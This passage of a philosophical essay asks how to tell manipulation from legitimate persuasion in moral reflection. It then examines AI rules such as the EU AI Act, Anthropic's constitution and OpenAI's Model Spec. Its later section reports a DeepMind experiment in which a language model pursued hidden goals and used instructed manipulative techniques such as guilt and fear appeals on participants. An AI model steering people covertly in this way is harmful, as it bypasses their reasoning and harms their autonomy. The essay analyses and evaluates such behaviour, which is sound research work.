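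Yudkowsky anticipated the regress. Using a made-up word, he wrote, "You cannot ask what definition of flongy you would choose if you were flongier." His solution was to start with improvements that don't require a definition of wisdom, such as knowing more and thinking faster. The improved person can then say what wisdom is, a person who is wise in that sense can revise the definition, and so on, always starting from the person as she is. This stops the regress because each step uses only what earlier steps have supplied.

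Letting the reflecting person's own standards decide doesn't ensure that different starting points lead to the same endpoint. Yudkowsky accepted that there might be several stable endpoints, each the best by its own criterion, and said he could live with that as long as we end up somewhere nice to live. But an altruist and an egoist might disagree about which endpoints are nice.

Arbital explains why approval afterwards can't justify an influence. If a pill would make you think murder is right, taking it doesn't make murder right. What is right for you depends on extrapolating your mind as it is now, not the mind the pill would give you. This excludes conditioning without treating Ruth's present opinions as final, since extrapolation may overturn them. But it doesn't settle whether reading the egoist novel is part of extrapolating the altruist's mind or is more like taking the pill.

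Yudkowsky also worried about vetoes. He imagined showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800, and thought that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If their approval had been required, they might have prevented a good deal of moral progress. But he didn't want to trust the process blindly either, so he considered appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. This judge could still reject a good future, as the abolitionists might have.

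At first he also proposed that our distant future selves should find it easier to stop an action than to start one, though he soon doubted that this belonged in the AI's initial design. Ruth could use a version of this idea when she reads the books she distrusts. She might let them persuade her to postpone a decision about marriage, but she wouldn't make the decision based on them alone.

### Designing the procedure

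A reflecting person has to make many choices before she begins. In *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor describes his favourite setting, a comfortable retreat with a superintelligent adviser and the means to experiment on simulated copies of oneself. One copy could read the same philosophers in a different order, and another could grow up in a richer or poorer family.

Even there, it isn't obvious which conditions would leave her reflection undistorted. Somebody must decide whether she should be alone, which may make her lonely, or have company, which will influence her. Without rivals to impress, she may think more carefully, or she may drift towards values that could never motivate her in ordinary life. If the outside world is paused, she won't feel the urgency that leads some people to devote their lives to a cause.

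Gloor concludes that anyone who can make these choices before reflecting is already forming convictions, so she may be entitled to form some moral convictions at that stage too. Her intuitions about familiar moral questions may be more reliable than her intuitions about how to arrange a series of virtual-reality experiments. He calls a strategy conservative if it protects existing convictions and open-minded if it doesn't, and he thinks neither extreme suits most people.

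This explains why the altruist isn't necessarily being dogmatic if she refuses to let a novel decide whether she stays an altruist. But Ruth can say the same about her trust in the elders, and the egoist about his egoism. Gloor's argument allows all of them to keep their convictions, so it can't help someone who doubts her own convictions and wants to know whether to protect them.

### Unavoidable standards and hopes for convergence

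The best defence of relying on one's own standards is that there is nothing else to rely on, since even if Ruth adopts a philosopher's criterion, she does so because it convinces her. In a reply to a comment on his essay, Carlsmith wrote that he had once been drawn to an argument much like Gloor's, that reflecting as well as one can makes sense whether or not values exist independently of us. He has since become more doubtful that "reflecting as well as one can" describes a definite procedure.

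The defence seems right but limited. It shows that Ruth must use some of her own standards, and it still lets her test some against others, as Bob could with his upbringing. But a well-indoctrinated person must also rely on her own standards, and those standards may have come from the indoctrinator.

The choice of procedure would matter less if most procedures led to the same conclusions. Carlsmith thinks hardly any plausible idealized version of him would want to spend its life eating bricks, so he can reject that life without first choosing among those versions. Gloor's experiments could test for convergence directly. If a hundred copies of Ruth read the same books in different orders and 95 reached the same view about marriage, the order would matter little. If they split evenly, her values on this question would be what Gloor calls under-defined, meaning nothing about her settles what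 they are.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives reasons to expect less convergence than today's agreement suggests. People with different values all want health and wealth because these help with almost any aim. Once both are plentiful, someone who values pleasure and someone who values getting what one wants may prefer very different lives. People have also done little moral reflection so far, so their views may be close only in the way that two walkers who leave the same spot in different directions are still close after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Forethought expects that people who endorse different ways of reflecting could diverge widely without making any factual or logical mistakes.

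A small calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose two people start together and each takes one-metre steps in random directions. After *n* steps, their typical distance apart (the square root of the average squared distance) is √(2*n*) metres, which is about 4.5 metres after ten steps and 447 metres after 100,000. Now suppose that before each step, both first move a tenth of the way towards the same well. Their typical distance apart then never exceeds √(2/0.19), or about 3.2 metres.

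So even a weak pull towards a common point is enough to keep people together. Moral truth might provide that pull, but so might a bias that all humans share, or an irresistible novel. Carlsmith raises the possibility that an idea could capture every version of him on the way to full information and still be, in some sense, wrong. Convergence would make the choice of procedure less important, but it wouldn't show that the shared conclusion deserves trust.

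We can also hope for convergence only among procedures that we have already selected as reasonable, because conditioning can lead people to almost any view. Looking for agreement between people isn't neutral either. Yudkowsky expected wishes to agree partly because enemies' hatreds cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. Altruism probably has the same advantage over egoism, since altruists can want the same outcome while each egoist wants the most for himself. An egoist could fairly object to a method that fulfills only shared wishes.

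### The novel, the speaker and the film by the person's own standards

If the altruist rejects the novel in advance, and an egoist rejects an equally persuasive altruist novel in the same way, both keep the views they started with.

They could improve on this by judging the books before knowing which way they lead. A friend could describe to each of them the techniques of a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors. The friend would say that the novel will change how much they think they owe other people, but not whether they will think they owe more or less. If the altruist would accept the book on this description and rejects it only after hearing that it favours egoism, she is relying on the answer she wanted reflection to test. If she rejects it without knowing which way it leads, her standard is at least even-handed, though it also excludes some books that might have made her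 a better altruist.

The proposal works best in the case of the speaker who can argue either side of assisted dying. Most of his listeners presumably don't want a beautiful voice to settle the question for them, but like Bob, they may not realize that it has. To check, they could read a plain transcript a week later and see whether they still agree. Supporters and opponents of assisted dying could both accept this check, because it holds the listeners to a standard they already have. Asking them during the speech whether they agree would be less useful, because they may applaud whichever side he argues.

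Under this rule, whether the documentary's music distorts reflection depends on the viewer. One woman thinks she should judge such things calmly, so she discounts the cello's effect on her. Another thinks she has spent years avoiding the facts about pigs, so she welcomes anything that helps her take them in. The butcher and the vegan could question both women and agree about which standard each one holds. They would also have to agree that, under this rule, the same music is a distortion for one viewer and a help for the other. A third woman trusts both her calm judgment and her tears, so the rule gives her no answer until she decides which to trust about pigs.

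## What to do when some circularity remains

A person who trusts both her calm judgment and her tearful reaction still has to decide whether to eat pork. If every usable criterion for manipulation depends partly on her view about eating pigs, she can't wait for a neutral one. She could accept the circularity, try to reduce it, or stop relying on a single criterion. Philosophers have defended versions of each option.

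### Letting rules and verdicts correct each other

In reflective equilibrium, the exclusion rule is one more belief that a person can revise along with her others, so she doesn't have to settle it first. Suppose the altruist believes that novels are a good way to learn how to live and that egoism is wrong. The egoist novel brings these beliefs into conflict. She could give up either one, or decide that novels show what a life feels like but not whether it is a good life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of the method refuse to exclude unjustified beliefs at the outset, because they think people have to work out what counts as justified through reflection.

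Knight argues in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so we have little choice but to rely on human judgment of some kind. Strict filters can also backfire. Rawls wanted to discard hesitant judgments. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who feels some pull towards equality and liberty but isn't confident about either. Rawls's filter would discard the hesitant judgments and keep the commitments, which is what anyone who had indoctrinated him would want.

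Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, discuss the complaint that Rawls begged moral questions by excluding the judgments of people who are upset. They would leave decisions about which judgments to exclude to separate theories of when we can trust intuition, memory or testimony. These theories serve as background to the reflection and need the same kind of justification as everything else. A viewer of the slaughterhouse documentary could similarly use what she knows about her own tears. If films that made her cry have often turned out to mislead her about the facts, she has a reason to be careful that doesn't come from her views on pigs.

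A well-built manipulative system of views is a hard test for this method. A captor might teach his prisoner that the Leader is always right, that people who criticize the Leader are ill, and that doubt is the first symptom. She then takes any criticism of the Leader as confirmation that the critic is ill, and her own doubts as symptoms, so her principles and judgments agree perfectly.

The philosopher Catherine Elgin warned that beliefs may support one another only because of "a judicious disregard for contravening considerations". She therefore wants some beliefs to have credibility of their own from the start. That would help if the prisoner began with the beliefs she held before her capture, but not if she began with her current ones, which the captor supplied.

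Norman Daniels proposed a more useful safeguard, which he called an independence constraint (it differs from Wright's condition, despite the similar name). A background theory adds support to a moral principle only if it rests on different judgments from those that already support the principle. The prisoner's theory about critics rests on the judgment that the Leader is right, so it can't give her a further reason to believe him. The altruist breaks the same rule if she calls the novel corrupting because it turns people into egoists, then cites its corrupting influence as a reason to reject egoism.

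Many manipulative systems would probably fail this test. Millgram's *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* (2014) reports that most positions, including his own, fail when he challenges them on their own terms. But a careful captor could introduce the prisoner to some real critics who lie and take bribes, and let her find this out for herself. She would then have evidence of her own for distrusting critics. Reflective equilibrium can't exclude a system built that well, so someone who relies on it has to accept that reaching equilibrium proves rather little.

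Millgram thinks the method suits grammar better than most of philosophy. Linguists test proposed rules against what native speakers find acceptable, and the speakers can't all be badly wrong, because a language works only if its users share it. But a society can work for centuries while most of its members are badly wrong about slavery. He suggests that when all your views fit together, you should take that as a signal to try out a critic's views. The altruist would then read the novel because nothing else gave her reason to doubt her altruism.

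Millgram was developing a proposal by Menachem Fisch and Yitzhak Benbaji, who think people can take in deep criticism when it comes from someone they trust enough. The prisoner would benefit from such a critic, but her captor probably decides whom she meets.

### Explaining values and responses together

John McDowell and David Wiggins thought that some circles of this kind were harmless. McDowell began with qualities such as colour. On his definition, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, if a rose is red, it is red because it is disposed to look a certain way to us. In *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985), he kept the link to human responses but added that a value *merits* its response, whereas a colour merely causes one. He compared values with danger, which merits fear even if a reckless man feels none. We can't work out which things merit fear without using our sense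 of what is dangerous.

Wiggins's *A Sensible Subjectivism?* (1987) uses humour as one of its examples. Nobody can fully explain what is funny without mentioning amusement, or the reverse. We can still improve our sense of humour by comparing jokes, perhaps noticing that one worked only because it was cruel. The circularity does no harm, as with Wright's use of the word "red", because Wiggins wasn't trying to define either idea in simpler terms.

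Accounts like these give up Wright's independence condition, but they explain why the altruist may use her compassion to judge a book that attacks compassion. She can't think about the question without some response of that kind.

But a sect can have matching pairs of its own. Its members feel revulsion at whatever they call unclean, they think that unclean things merit revulsion, and with practice they become very discerning. In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Simon Blackburn made a similar objection using the word "cute", as some men apply it to women. The men may be good at noticing the quality they respond to, but they shouldn't respond to it in that way. McDowell and Wiggins can reply that we can criticize a response as unmerited. However, we would be using our own sensibility to do so, and the sect would use its own to criticize us. The egoist hero's magnificence and the reader's admiration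 for him are also a matching pair.

### Assuming only rules of discussion

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas hoped to assume much less. According to his discourse ethics, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it as participants in a discussion. In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), he adopted rules for that discussion from the legal theorist Robert Alexy:

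- Anyone who can speak and act may take part.
- Anyone may question any claim, make any claim, and express their attitudes, desires and needs.
- Nobody may use coercion to keep people from exercising these rights.

Habermas argued that people who seriously try to convince someone have already accepted such rules. If you lied to a friend to change her mind, it would be odd to say that you convinced her rather than talked her into it. Someone who argues against the rules relies on them while denying them, which Habermas called a performative contradiction. If he is right, the altruist and the egoist both commit themselves to the rules as soon as they start arguing about egoism.

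The rules deal well with the speaker who can argue either side of assisted dying. Patients, doctors and opponents would be free to answer him and question his figures without anyone first having to decide whether assisted dying is wrong.

But the rules aren't morally neutral, as Seyla Benhabib, who defends a version of discourse ethics, pointed out in *Situating the Self* (1992). Admitting everyone who can speak expresses what she calls universal moral respect, and giving them all the same rights to speak, object and change the subject expresses egalitarian reciprocity. Someone who believes in a natural hierarchy would reject both principles. Benhabib keeps them and openly presents them as moral commitments. She thinks participants can question even these principles during the conversation, though they rely on them in doing so.

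The egoist can also accept the rules without giving up much. He may let the altruist speak and answer her honestly, because he wants to know whether he is right, and then still act in his own interest. Albrecht Wellmer, another German philosopher, objected to Habermas that our duty to consider an argument, whoever makes it, is different from our moral duties to people, which we have however well or badly they argue.

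The pigs are at a greater disadvantage than the egoist because they can't speak. Unless someone speaks for them, the participants will decide how much a pig's fear matters. The vegan would want the pigs to have a representative, but the butcher would question that person's authority. When people disagree about whose interests count, choosing whom to invite largely settles the dispute.

### Appealing to moral truth

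A moral realist might say that we should judge a criterion by whether it leads people to true moral views, not by whether everyone involved accepts it. The altruist would then have to find out which criteria do this.

She could try each one on fifty moral questions and count how often it led her to the right answer. But, as with the track record of disgust, the right answers would themselves have to come from moral judgment.

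The philosopher William Alston studied the same difficulty for the senses in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), which considers arguments that sense perception is reliable because of its good record. Suppose a woman looks at a table, judges that there is a cup on it, and notes that she is right. She does this with thousands of objects and concludes that her eyes are reliable. Her conclusion isn't one of her premises, so the argument isn't circular in the usual sense. But she has to use her eyes, or her other senses, to know that the premises are true. Alston called this epistemic circularity.

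He held that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. If a person's eyes are in fact reliable, she is justified in believing what she sees, and she may infer from it that her eyes are reliable. But the argument is no use to anyone who seriously doubts their eyes, and a believer in crystal balls could make the same argument by checking the ball's predictions against further gazing.

A realist can say the same about moral judgment. If the altruist's moral judgments are reliable, she can check her criterion against them and be justified in trusting it, and so can the egoist if his are the reliable ones. But neither can tell from the check whose judgments are reliable.

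Hardly anyone stops trusting their eyes because of Alston's circle, and he later argued that it is reasonable to keep using well-established ways of forming beliefs until we have a reason to stop. But perception also has support that it could have lacked. People who trust their eyes can usually predict where a ball will land, touch mostly agrees with sight, and strangers can agree on how many cups are on a table. Moral judgment has much less such support if, as Wright argues, moral facts have no effect on things like goldfish or thermometers.

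People who share some answers can still partly check a criterion. The butcher and the vegan might agree on forty of the fifty questions, including whether slavery is wrong. If a criterion would have excluded the best arguments against slavery, both of them should reject it. If a criterion passes, they would still have to assume that what works on agreed questions also works on disputed ones before using it on the question of pigs. The butcher may doubt this if pigs differ from people in ways that matter, and the vegan may doubt it if most people are prejudiced against pigs.

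### Treating the line as a moral stand

The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson would have expected these attempts at neutrality to fail. As an emotivist, he thought that moral judgments express attitudes and invite others to share them. On his rough model, "This is good" means "I approve of this; do so as well." In *Ethics and Language* (1944), he contrasted rational methods, which change attitudes by changing beliefs, with persuasive methods, which use things like emotive words, metaphor and tone of voice. He didn't think persuasion was always objectionable. He saw when to use it as a moral question, which people would have to answer by forming and defending attitudes.

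In 1938 he had also described persuasive definitions, which give a familiar word a new descriptive meaning while keeping its emotional force. An altruist might define manipulation as influence that weakens people's concern for others, while an egoist might define it as influence that makes people feel guilty about looking after themselves. Each would be using the bad reputation of the word "manipulation" to recruit support. (Byrnes's suspicion that the word partly records our disapproval fits well with this.)

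Treating the line as a moral stand is at least honest. If the altruist says she won't read the novel because she doesn't want to stop caring about other people, she isn't claiming to have found a neutral flaw in it, and an egoist knows what he would have to dispute.

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre objected that if emotivism were true, there would be no genuine difference between manipulative and non-manipulative social relations. He takes his account of the difference from Kant. To treat someone as an end is to offer her what you take to be good reasons and let her assess them, which makes sense only if some reasons are good by a standard that is neither yours nor hers. Emotivists have no such standard. On their view, moral argument and indoctrination are both attempts to bring someone else's attitudes into line with one's own.

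An emotivist can answer that the techniques are very different, since one involves lies, threats and sleep deprivation, and he is free to detest it. But he can only claim that his dislike has a better basis than the captor's enthusiasm by expressing another attitude. MacIntyre's objection shows what emotivists have to give up, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

A realist, like an emotivist, can treat an exclusion rule as a moral stand. Once she has run out of neutral arguments, she may have to say where she stands and why. Neither can use the rule to settle a dispute with someone who starts from different values. If the altruist tells the egoist that she rejects the novel out of loyalty to her values, he learns about her loyalty but gains no reason to doubt egoism.

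### Doing without a definition

Perhaps the mistake was to look for a rule with a single criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes philosophers who think nobody can define manipulation from those who think we can do the important work without defining it.

Shlomo Cohen belongs to the first group. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, which has many criteria, none of them necessary. Cohen lists ten:

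- what kind of intention the influencer has
- how strong that intention is
- whether he gets into the target's head
- whether he exploits a psychological vulnerability
- whether he bypasses or subverts her rational control
- whether the influence lacks transparency
- how it affects her
- whether he acts for his own sake
- whether she becomes a pawn in his larger plan
- whether people would expect little influence in that situation

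The more of these ten features an influence has, the closer it is to a typical case of manipulation. If each feature were either present or absent, there would be 1,024 possible combinations, and we would need a way to sort them. In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, Cohen (2025) argues that we sort them by perception, and that we call an influence manipulation when we see it as operating a person like a machine.

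One of Cohen's examples is a person who tells a partner to accept a job offer or the relationship is over. This could be a fair reminder of the consequences of refusing, manipulative pressure, or an outright threat. Cohen points out that the words are the same in each case, and that the difference depends on factors such as how each person reads the other's intentions and seriousness.

This probably describes how people use the word better than any definition, but it is hard to use as a rule for excluding arguments. The altruist and the egoist may agree that the novelist got into her head and didn't disclose his techniques. They won't agree on whether he exploited a weakness or whether the effect on her was bad. If she thinks the book operated her like a machine and he thinks it opened her eyes, they have no further test to apply. Cohen also thinks that manipulation isn't typically bad, since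 a good deal of it just smooths over awkwardness between people. So even if she recognized that she had been manipulated, she wouldn't know from that alone whether to discard the resulting belief.

Anne Barnhill takes the more practical view in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022). She discusses how Barack Obama's 2012 campaign contacted undecided voters with information about his positions on the issues they cared about most. On some accounts of manipulation, these messages weren't manipulative if everything in them was true, while on others the answer depends on how broadly informed a voter ought to be. Barnhill doubts that philosophers will agree on an account, or that agreement would help much.

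She suggests asking which features of an influence trouble people. Is it covert? Is anything in it false, misleading or skewed in one direction? Does it play on psychological weaknesses? Does it cause inappropriate emotions, and who judges them inappropriate? A strict definition might do harm. If philosophers decided that manipulation had to be covert, they might stop examining a political advertisement that openly stokes racist fears.

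This seems like good advice for someone reflecting on a moral question. If she learns that a campaign told her about only half of a candidate's positions, she knows to look up the other half. Learning that the campaign was "manipulative" would help her much less. The candidate's supporters and opponents could also agree on what the messages left out. They may still disagree about which emotions are appropriate, but they can see that this is the point in dispute.

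Sophie Gibert also thinks we can do without a definition, though for a different reason. Her paper *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (abstract in Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4*, 2023) rejects the common view that manipulation is wrong because of what it does to the target's reasoning. She argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is because it violates rights against interference, so the explanation needs moral premises. *Manipulation in Work and Play*, a reply to Gibert, objects that her examples of innocent manipulation come from legal advocacy, negotiation and games, where people dispute whether such tactics are innocent.

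If Gibert is right, showing that someone wronged the altruist wouldn't settle whether she should keep the belief he gave her. Showing that the racist was sincere wouldn't settle that either.

Judging one feature at a time also leaves the altruist without a general rule to keep her standards consistent. She may decide that lopsided characters are a serious fault in the egoist novel and then forgive them in *Uncle Tom's Cabin* without noticing the inconsistency.

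### Trusting what survives several criteria

In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins recommended studying a problem with several models that simplify it in different ways, and trusting the results they share. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies," he wrote. Someone reflecting on a moral question could do the same with rules for excluding manipulative arguments. Each rule depends on assumptions that somebody could reject, so she would trust only the conclusions she reaches under every rule.

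Suppose she uses three.

- *Plain facts.* Would she accept the conclusion after hearing only established facts, in plain prose? This assumes that stories and music reveal nothing about value that plain facts can't.
- *Both directions.* Would the same methods have failed to convince her of the opposite? This assumes that a sound conviction depends on what someone argues and not on how skilfully.
- *Her own standards.* Does she still accept the conclusion a week later, when she judges it in the way she thinks she should? This assumes that her present standards deserve some trust.

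The results below are invented. The woman lives in a society where the best scientists believe that fish feel nothing.

| Conclusion | Plain facts | Both directions | Her own standards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slaughterhouses should stun pigs properly before killing them | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Egoism is right | Fails | Fails | Survives |
| Assisted dying should be illegal | Survives | Fails | Survives |
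| There is nothing wrong with leaving fish to suffocate on deck | Survives | Survives | Survives |

She became an egoist by reading the novel. The facts alone don't persuade her, and a version with witty altruists and whining egoists changes her mind back. She is still delighted with the original a week after finishing it, but she sets egoism aside for now. The case against assisted dying moves her even in plain prose, but the speaker could have persuaded her of the opposite just as easily, so for now she sets that conclusion aside too.

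Two of her conclusions pass all three criteria. The one about pigs looks solid, since a butcher and a vegan could both accept it. The one about fish depends on the belief that fish feel nothing, which can't be tested by any of the criteria. Plain facts can't count against this belief, because her society treats it as an established fact. A moving film on behalf of fish only makes her laugh, so she passes the test of both directions. By her own standards she should care about anything that can suffer, but she is sure that fish can't. If the scientists are wrong, the same mistake has passed all three criteria.

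A calculation shows how much a shared assumption can matter. Suppose each criterion lets through 20% of mistaken conclusions. If the criteria fail independently of one another, the share that gets past all three is

*0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.*

Now suppose that half of each criterion's failures come from an assumption they all share. Then 10% of mistaken conclusions get past all three for that reason alone. Each criterion must let through one in nine of the others to keep its total at 20%, and if those failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

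*0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101, or about 10%.*

That is more than twelve times as many, even though each criterion on its own is as good as before. Nobody could measure the real rates without already knowing which moral conclusions are mistaken. But the comparison suggests that a fourth criterion won't help much if it rests on the same assumption. She would do better to follow Millgram's advice and listen to someone who doesn't make that assumption, such as a diver who has spent years watching how fish behave when they are hurt.

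Requiring agreement among the criteria also excludes many sound conclusions. If each criterion independently rejects 20% of sound conclusions, only 51% pass all three, and only 11% would pass ten. A person could also get rid of any conclusion she disliked by adding a criterion that rejects it. The altruist might add "exclude whatever makes people less kind", which would always rule out egoism. Something like Daniels's constraint would help, by letting her add a criterion only if she could defend it without mentioning the conclusions it would remove.

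Sometimes a conclusion and its opposite will both fail the tests. If neither "eating pork is wrong" nor "eating pork is fine" passes, the woman can suspend judgment, but she still has to choose what to eat. If she carries on as before, she will be relying on habits she hasn't tested. She might instead accept weaker support when less is at stake. If the case against pork passed two of the three tests, that might be enough for her to order the lentils tonight, but not to campaign for a ban that would close the local abattoir. How much support she should require depends on how bad each mistake would be, and the butcher and the vegan would disagree about that.

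## What written rules against AI manipulation assume

A person reflecting on her own choices answers only to herself, but legislators and AI companies have to write rules against manipulation that other people, or AI systems, will apply in millions of conversations. These rules use several of the criteria that philosophers have proposed. For each rule, we can ask whether it has definite content, whether people with opposed moral views could agree on what it excludes, and which values it assumes.

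### The European ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of distorting someone's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause someone significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

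The Article therefore combines hidden influence with impaired decision-making. "Subliminal" has a definite meaning, since an engineer can measure how long a message stays on a screen. "Purposefully manipulative" doesn't explain what manipulation is, so applying the ban depends mostly on the words about informed decisions. Those words are often easy to apply. An altruist and an egoist would agree, for example, that a borrower can't make an informed decision if a chatbot hides the interest rate on a loan.

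They are less likely to agree about harm. Suppose a hospital's chatbot covertly steers a dying man away from asking for an assisted death, and he dies in great pain three weeks later. A supporter of assisted dying will probably think the chatbot caused him significant harm. An opponent may dislike the trick just as much, but think it kept him from a serious wrong. If the chatbot had steered him towards an assisted death, their views on whether it harmed him might be reversed. A court would have to decide whether he was harmed before it could apply the Article.

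The Article also concerns decisions, and changing one's mind about morality isn't yet a decision to do anything. If a chatbot covertly turned the altruist into an egoist and she did nothing about it, the ban wouldn't apply. If she cancelled her donations, she would have made a decision, and the Article does cover harm to other people. But an altruist might say the chatbot had harmed the people her money would have helped, while an egoist would say she had merely stopped helping them. This limit is reasonable for a law that wasn't written to determine which arguments deserve weight in moral reflection.

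### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants its AI models to have. It tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is "accurate and relevant". If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should treat that as a warning sign.

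This rule avoids the main fault of a ban on all non-rational influence, because it allows appeals to sympathy and to the Golden Rule. The butcher and the vegan can both apply the word "accurate" to claims about how pigs behave before slaughter. But they can't agree on what is "relevant", as we saw with Noggle's ideal for beliefs. "Weakness" causes similar trouble. An egoist may regard pity for strangers as a weakness that charities exploit, while an altruist is glad to have it. (Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act, a separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, avoids this by listing age, disability, and social or economic situation, but then it doesn't protect most people from most appeals.)

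OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In an earlier edition, reposted on the Chinese developer site CSDN, OpenAI promises not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation, for undermining human autonomy". The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the revision of October 2026 left the document's firmest limits unchanged. The quoted promise doesn't define manipulation, so on its own it has little definite content.

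The revision gives more guidance under the heading of human agency, one of the five values around which OpenAI reorganized the document (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A passage that thezvi quotes warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should instead consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that she may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

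This is a modest use of idealization. The idea of a better-informed user serves only to identify what is worth mentioning to the actual user, who still makes the final decision. But somebody has to choose what to mention. If a woman asks for a pork chop recipe, a vegan may think that the pig's suffering is an overlooked consequence she would care about on reflection, while a butcher will think that mentioning it is unrequested moralizing.

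OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains that the company doesn't train models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Choosing which consequences to mention also requires moral judgment, on a smaller scale, and it's hard to see how a helpful adviser could avoid it. The new examples may not help much with hard cases, since thezvi complains that many of them have obvious answers.

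The Model Spec does better on questions with two familiar sides. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. In one example, a user who has called himself a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision and still gets both the supporters' and the critics' views. Someone who asked about assisted dying would presumably hear Monday's arguments and Tuesday's together. But few people would want a balanced answer about slavery, so this procedural norm requires a view about which questions deserve two sides.

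As thezvi describes it, the document also lets a person's later standards prevail over his earlier ones, as long as GPT checks with him first. If a user has told GPT not to let him order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake, GPT should ask whether he still wants it despite his earlier instruction. If he says yes, GPT should order it. Thezvi thinks people should be able to make such instructions harder to override.

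An altruist could use the same feature before reading the egoist novel, by telling GPT not to help her cancel her donations. After her conversion, she could lift the instruction just by saying that she remembered it and no longer wanted it. The rule favours neither altruism nor egoism, since an egoist could protect his savings in the same way. But it always lets a person's wishes after an experience override their earlier instructions, even if the experience was conditioning.

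The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) summarizes research for governments and makes no policy recommendations, so it has no rule of its own, but it does classify the problem. It puts "influence and manipulation" under malicious use, alongside cyberattacks, and risks to human autonomy under risks to society as a whole. The malicious use heading focuses on the purposes of whoever uses the AI, and the reader has to judge which purposes are malicious. Under this heading, Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments. Sound arguments can be effective too, so distinguishing manipulation from good advice requires some other measurement.

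### An attempt to measure the difference

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), treats manipulation as a kind of persuasion that works by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" a person's capacity to reason. It may exploit biases or misrepresent information. Rational persuasion, by contrast, succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny.

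The team distinguishes two kinds of harm. Manipulation is always harmful as a process, even when it fails, because it doesn't respect the person's ability to deliberate. It also has a harmful outcome if it changes her beliefs or behaviour to her detriment. The AI Act relies mainly on outcomes, but researchers can't ethically cause significant harm in an experiment, and testers need something they can observe before a model is released.

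The experiment involved 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, and the AI was Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each person dealt with a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. They gave their initial view on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

- *Explicit steering.* The AI had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques.
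- *Non-explicit steering.* The AI had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- *Cards.* People read a set of cards that favoured one side, without any AI.

Conversations with the AI lasted at least five exchanges. All participants then gave their view again and had a chance to act on it. In the policy studies, they could offer to sign a petition and donate part of a small bonus to a campaign group. The researchers had invented the groups, the funds and the supplements, and told participants this afterwards.

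The table shows how many people crossed the midpoint of the scale, out of those who started on the opposite side from the AI or the cards. The percentages come from the study's counts.

| | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

On public policy, the odds of switching sides were 2.1 times as high with explicit steering as with the cards, and 1.8 times as high with non-explicit steering. The AI also made people more willing to sign a petition, with about 40% agreeing after explicit steering and 39% after non-explicit steering, compared with 34% after reading the cards. It had no clear effect on donations.

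To measure the process, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model look for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt and false promises, in the policy conversations. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the AI's replies when it was instructed to use them (explicit steering) and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. But the two groups' rates of switching sides on policy didn't differ significantly.

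This result shows that we can't judge how manipulative a conversation was from how many minds it changed. The gap between the AI and the cards doesn't measure manipulation either, because a chatbot can answer questions and respond to objections, which a card can't. The team therefore calls this measure *persuasive* efficacy.

People were less likely to move towards the AI's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned a group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These correlations don't establish causation, since the AI may have appealed to guilt when a listener was already resisting.

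### Would the measures sort moral arguments?

The measures are clearest where a cue involves a fact. The next table summarizes four of the eight definitions and what someone has to decide in order to apply them.

| Cue | Definition in brief | What a labeller has to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False promise | Offering a reward that is highly unlikely to arrive | How likely the reward is |
| Appeal to fear | Causing excessive negative emotion by exaggerating or inventing dangers | How great the danger is, and how much fear it warrants |
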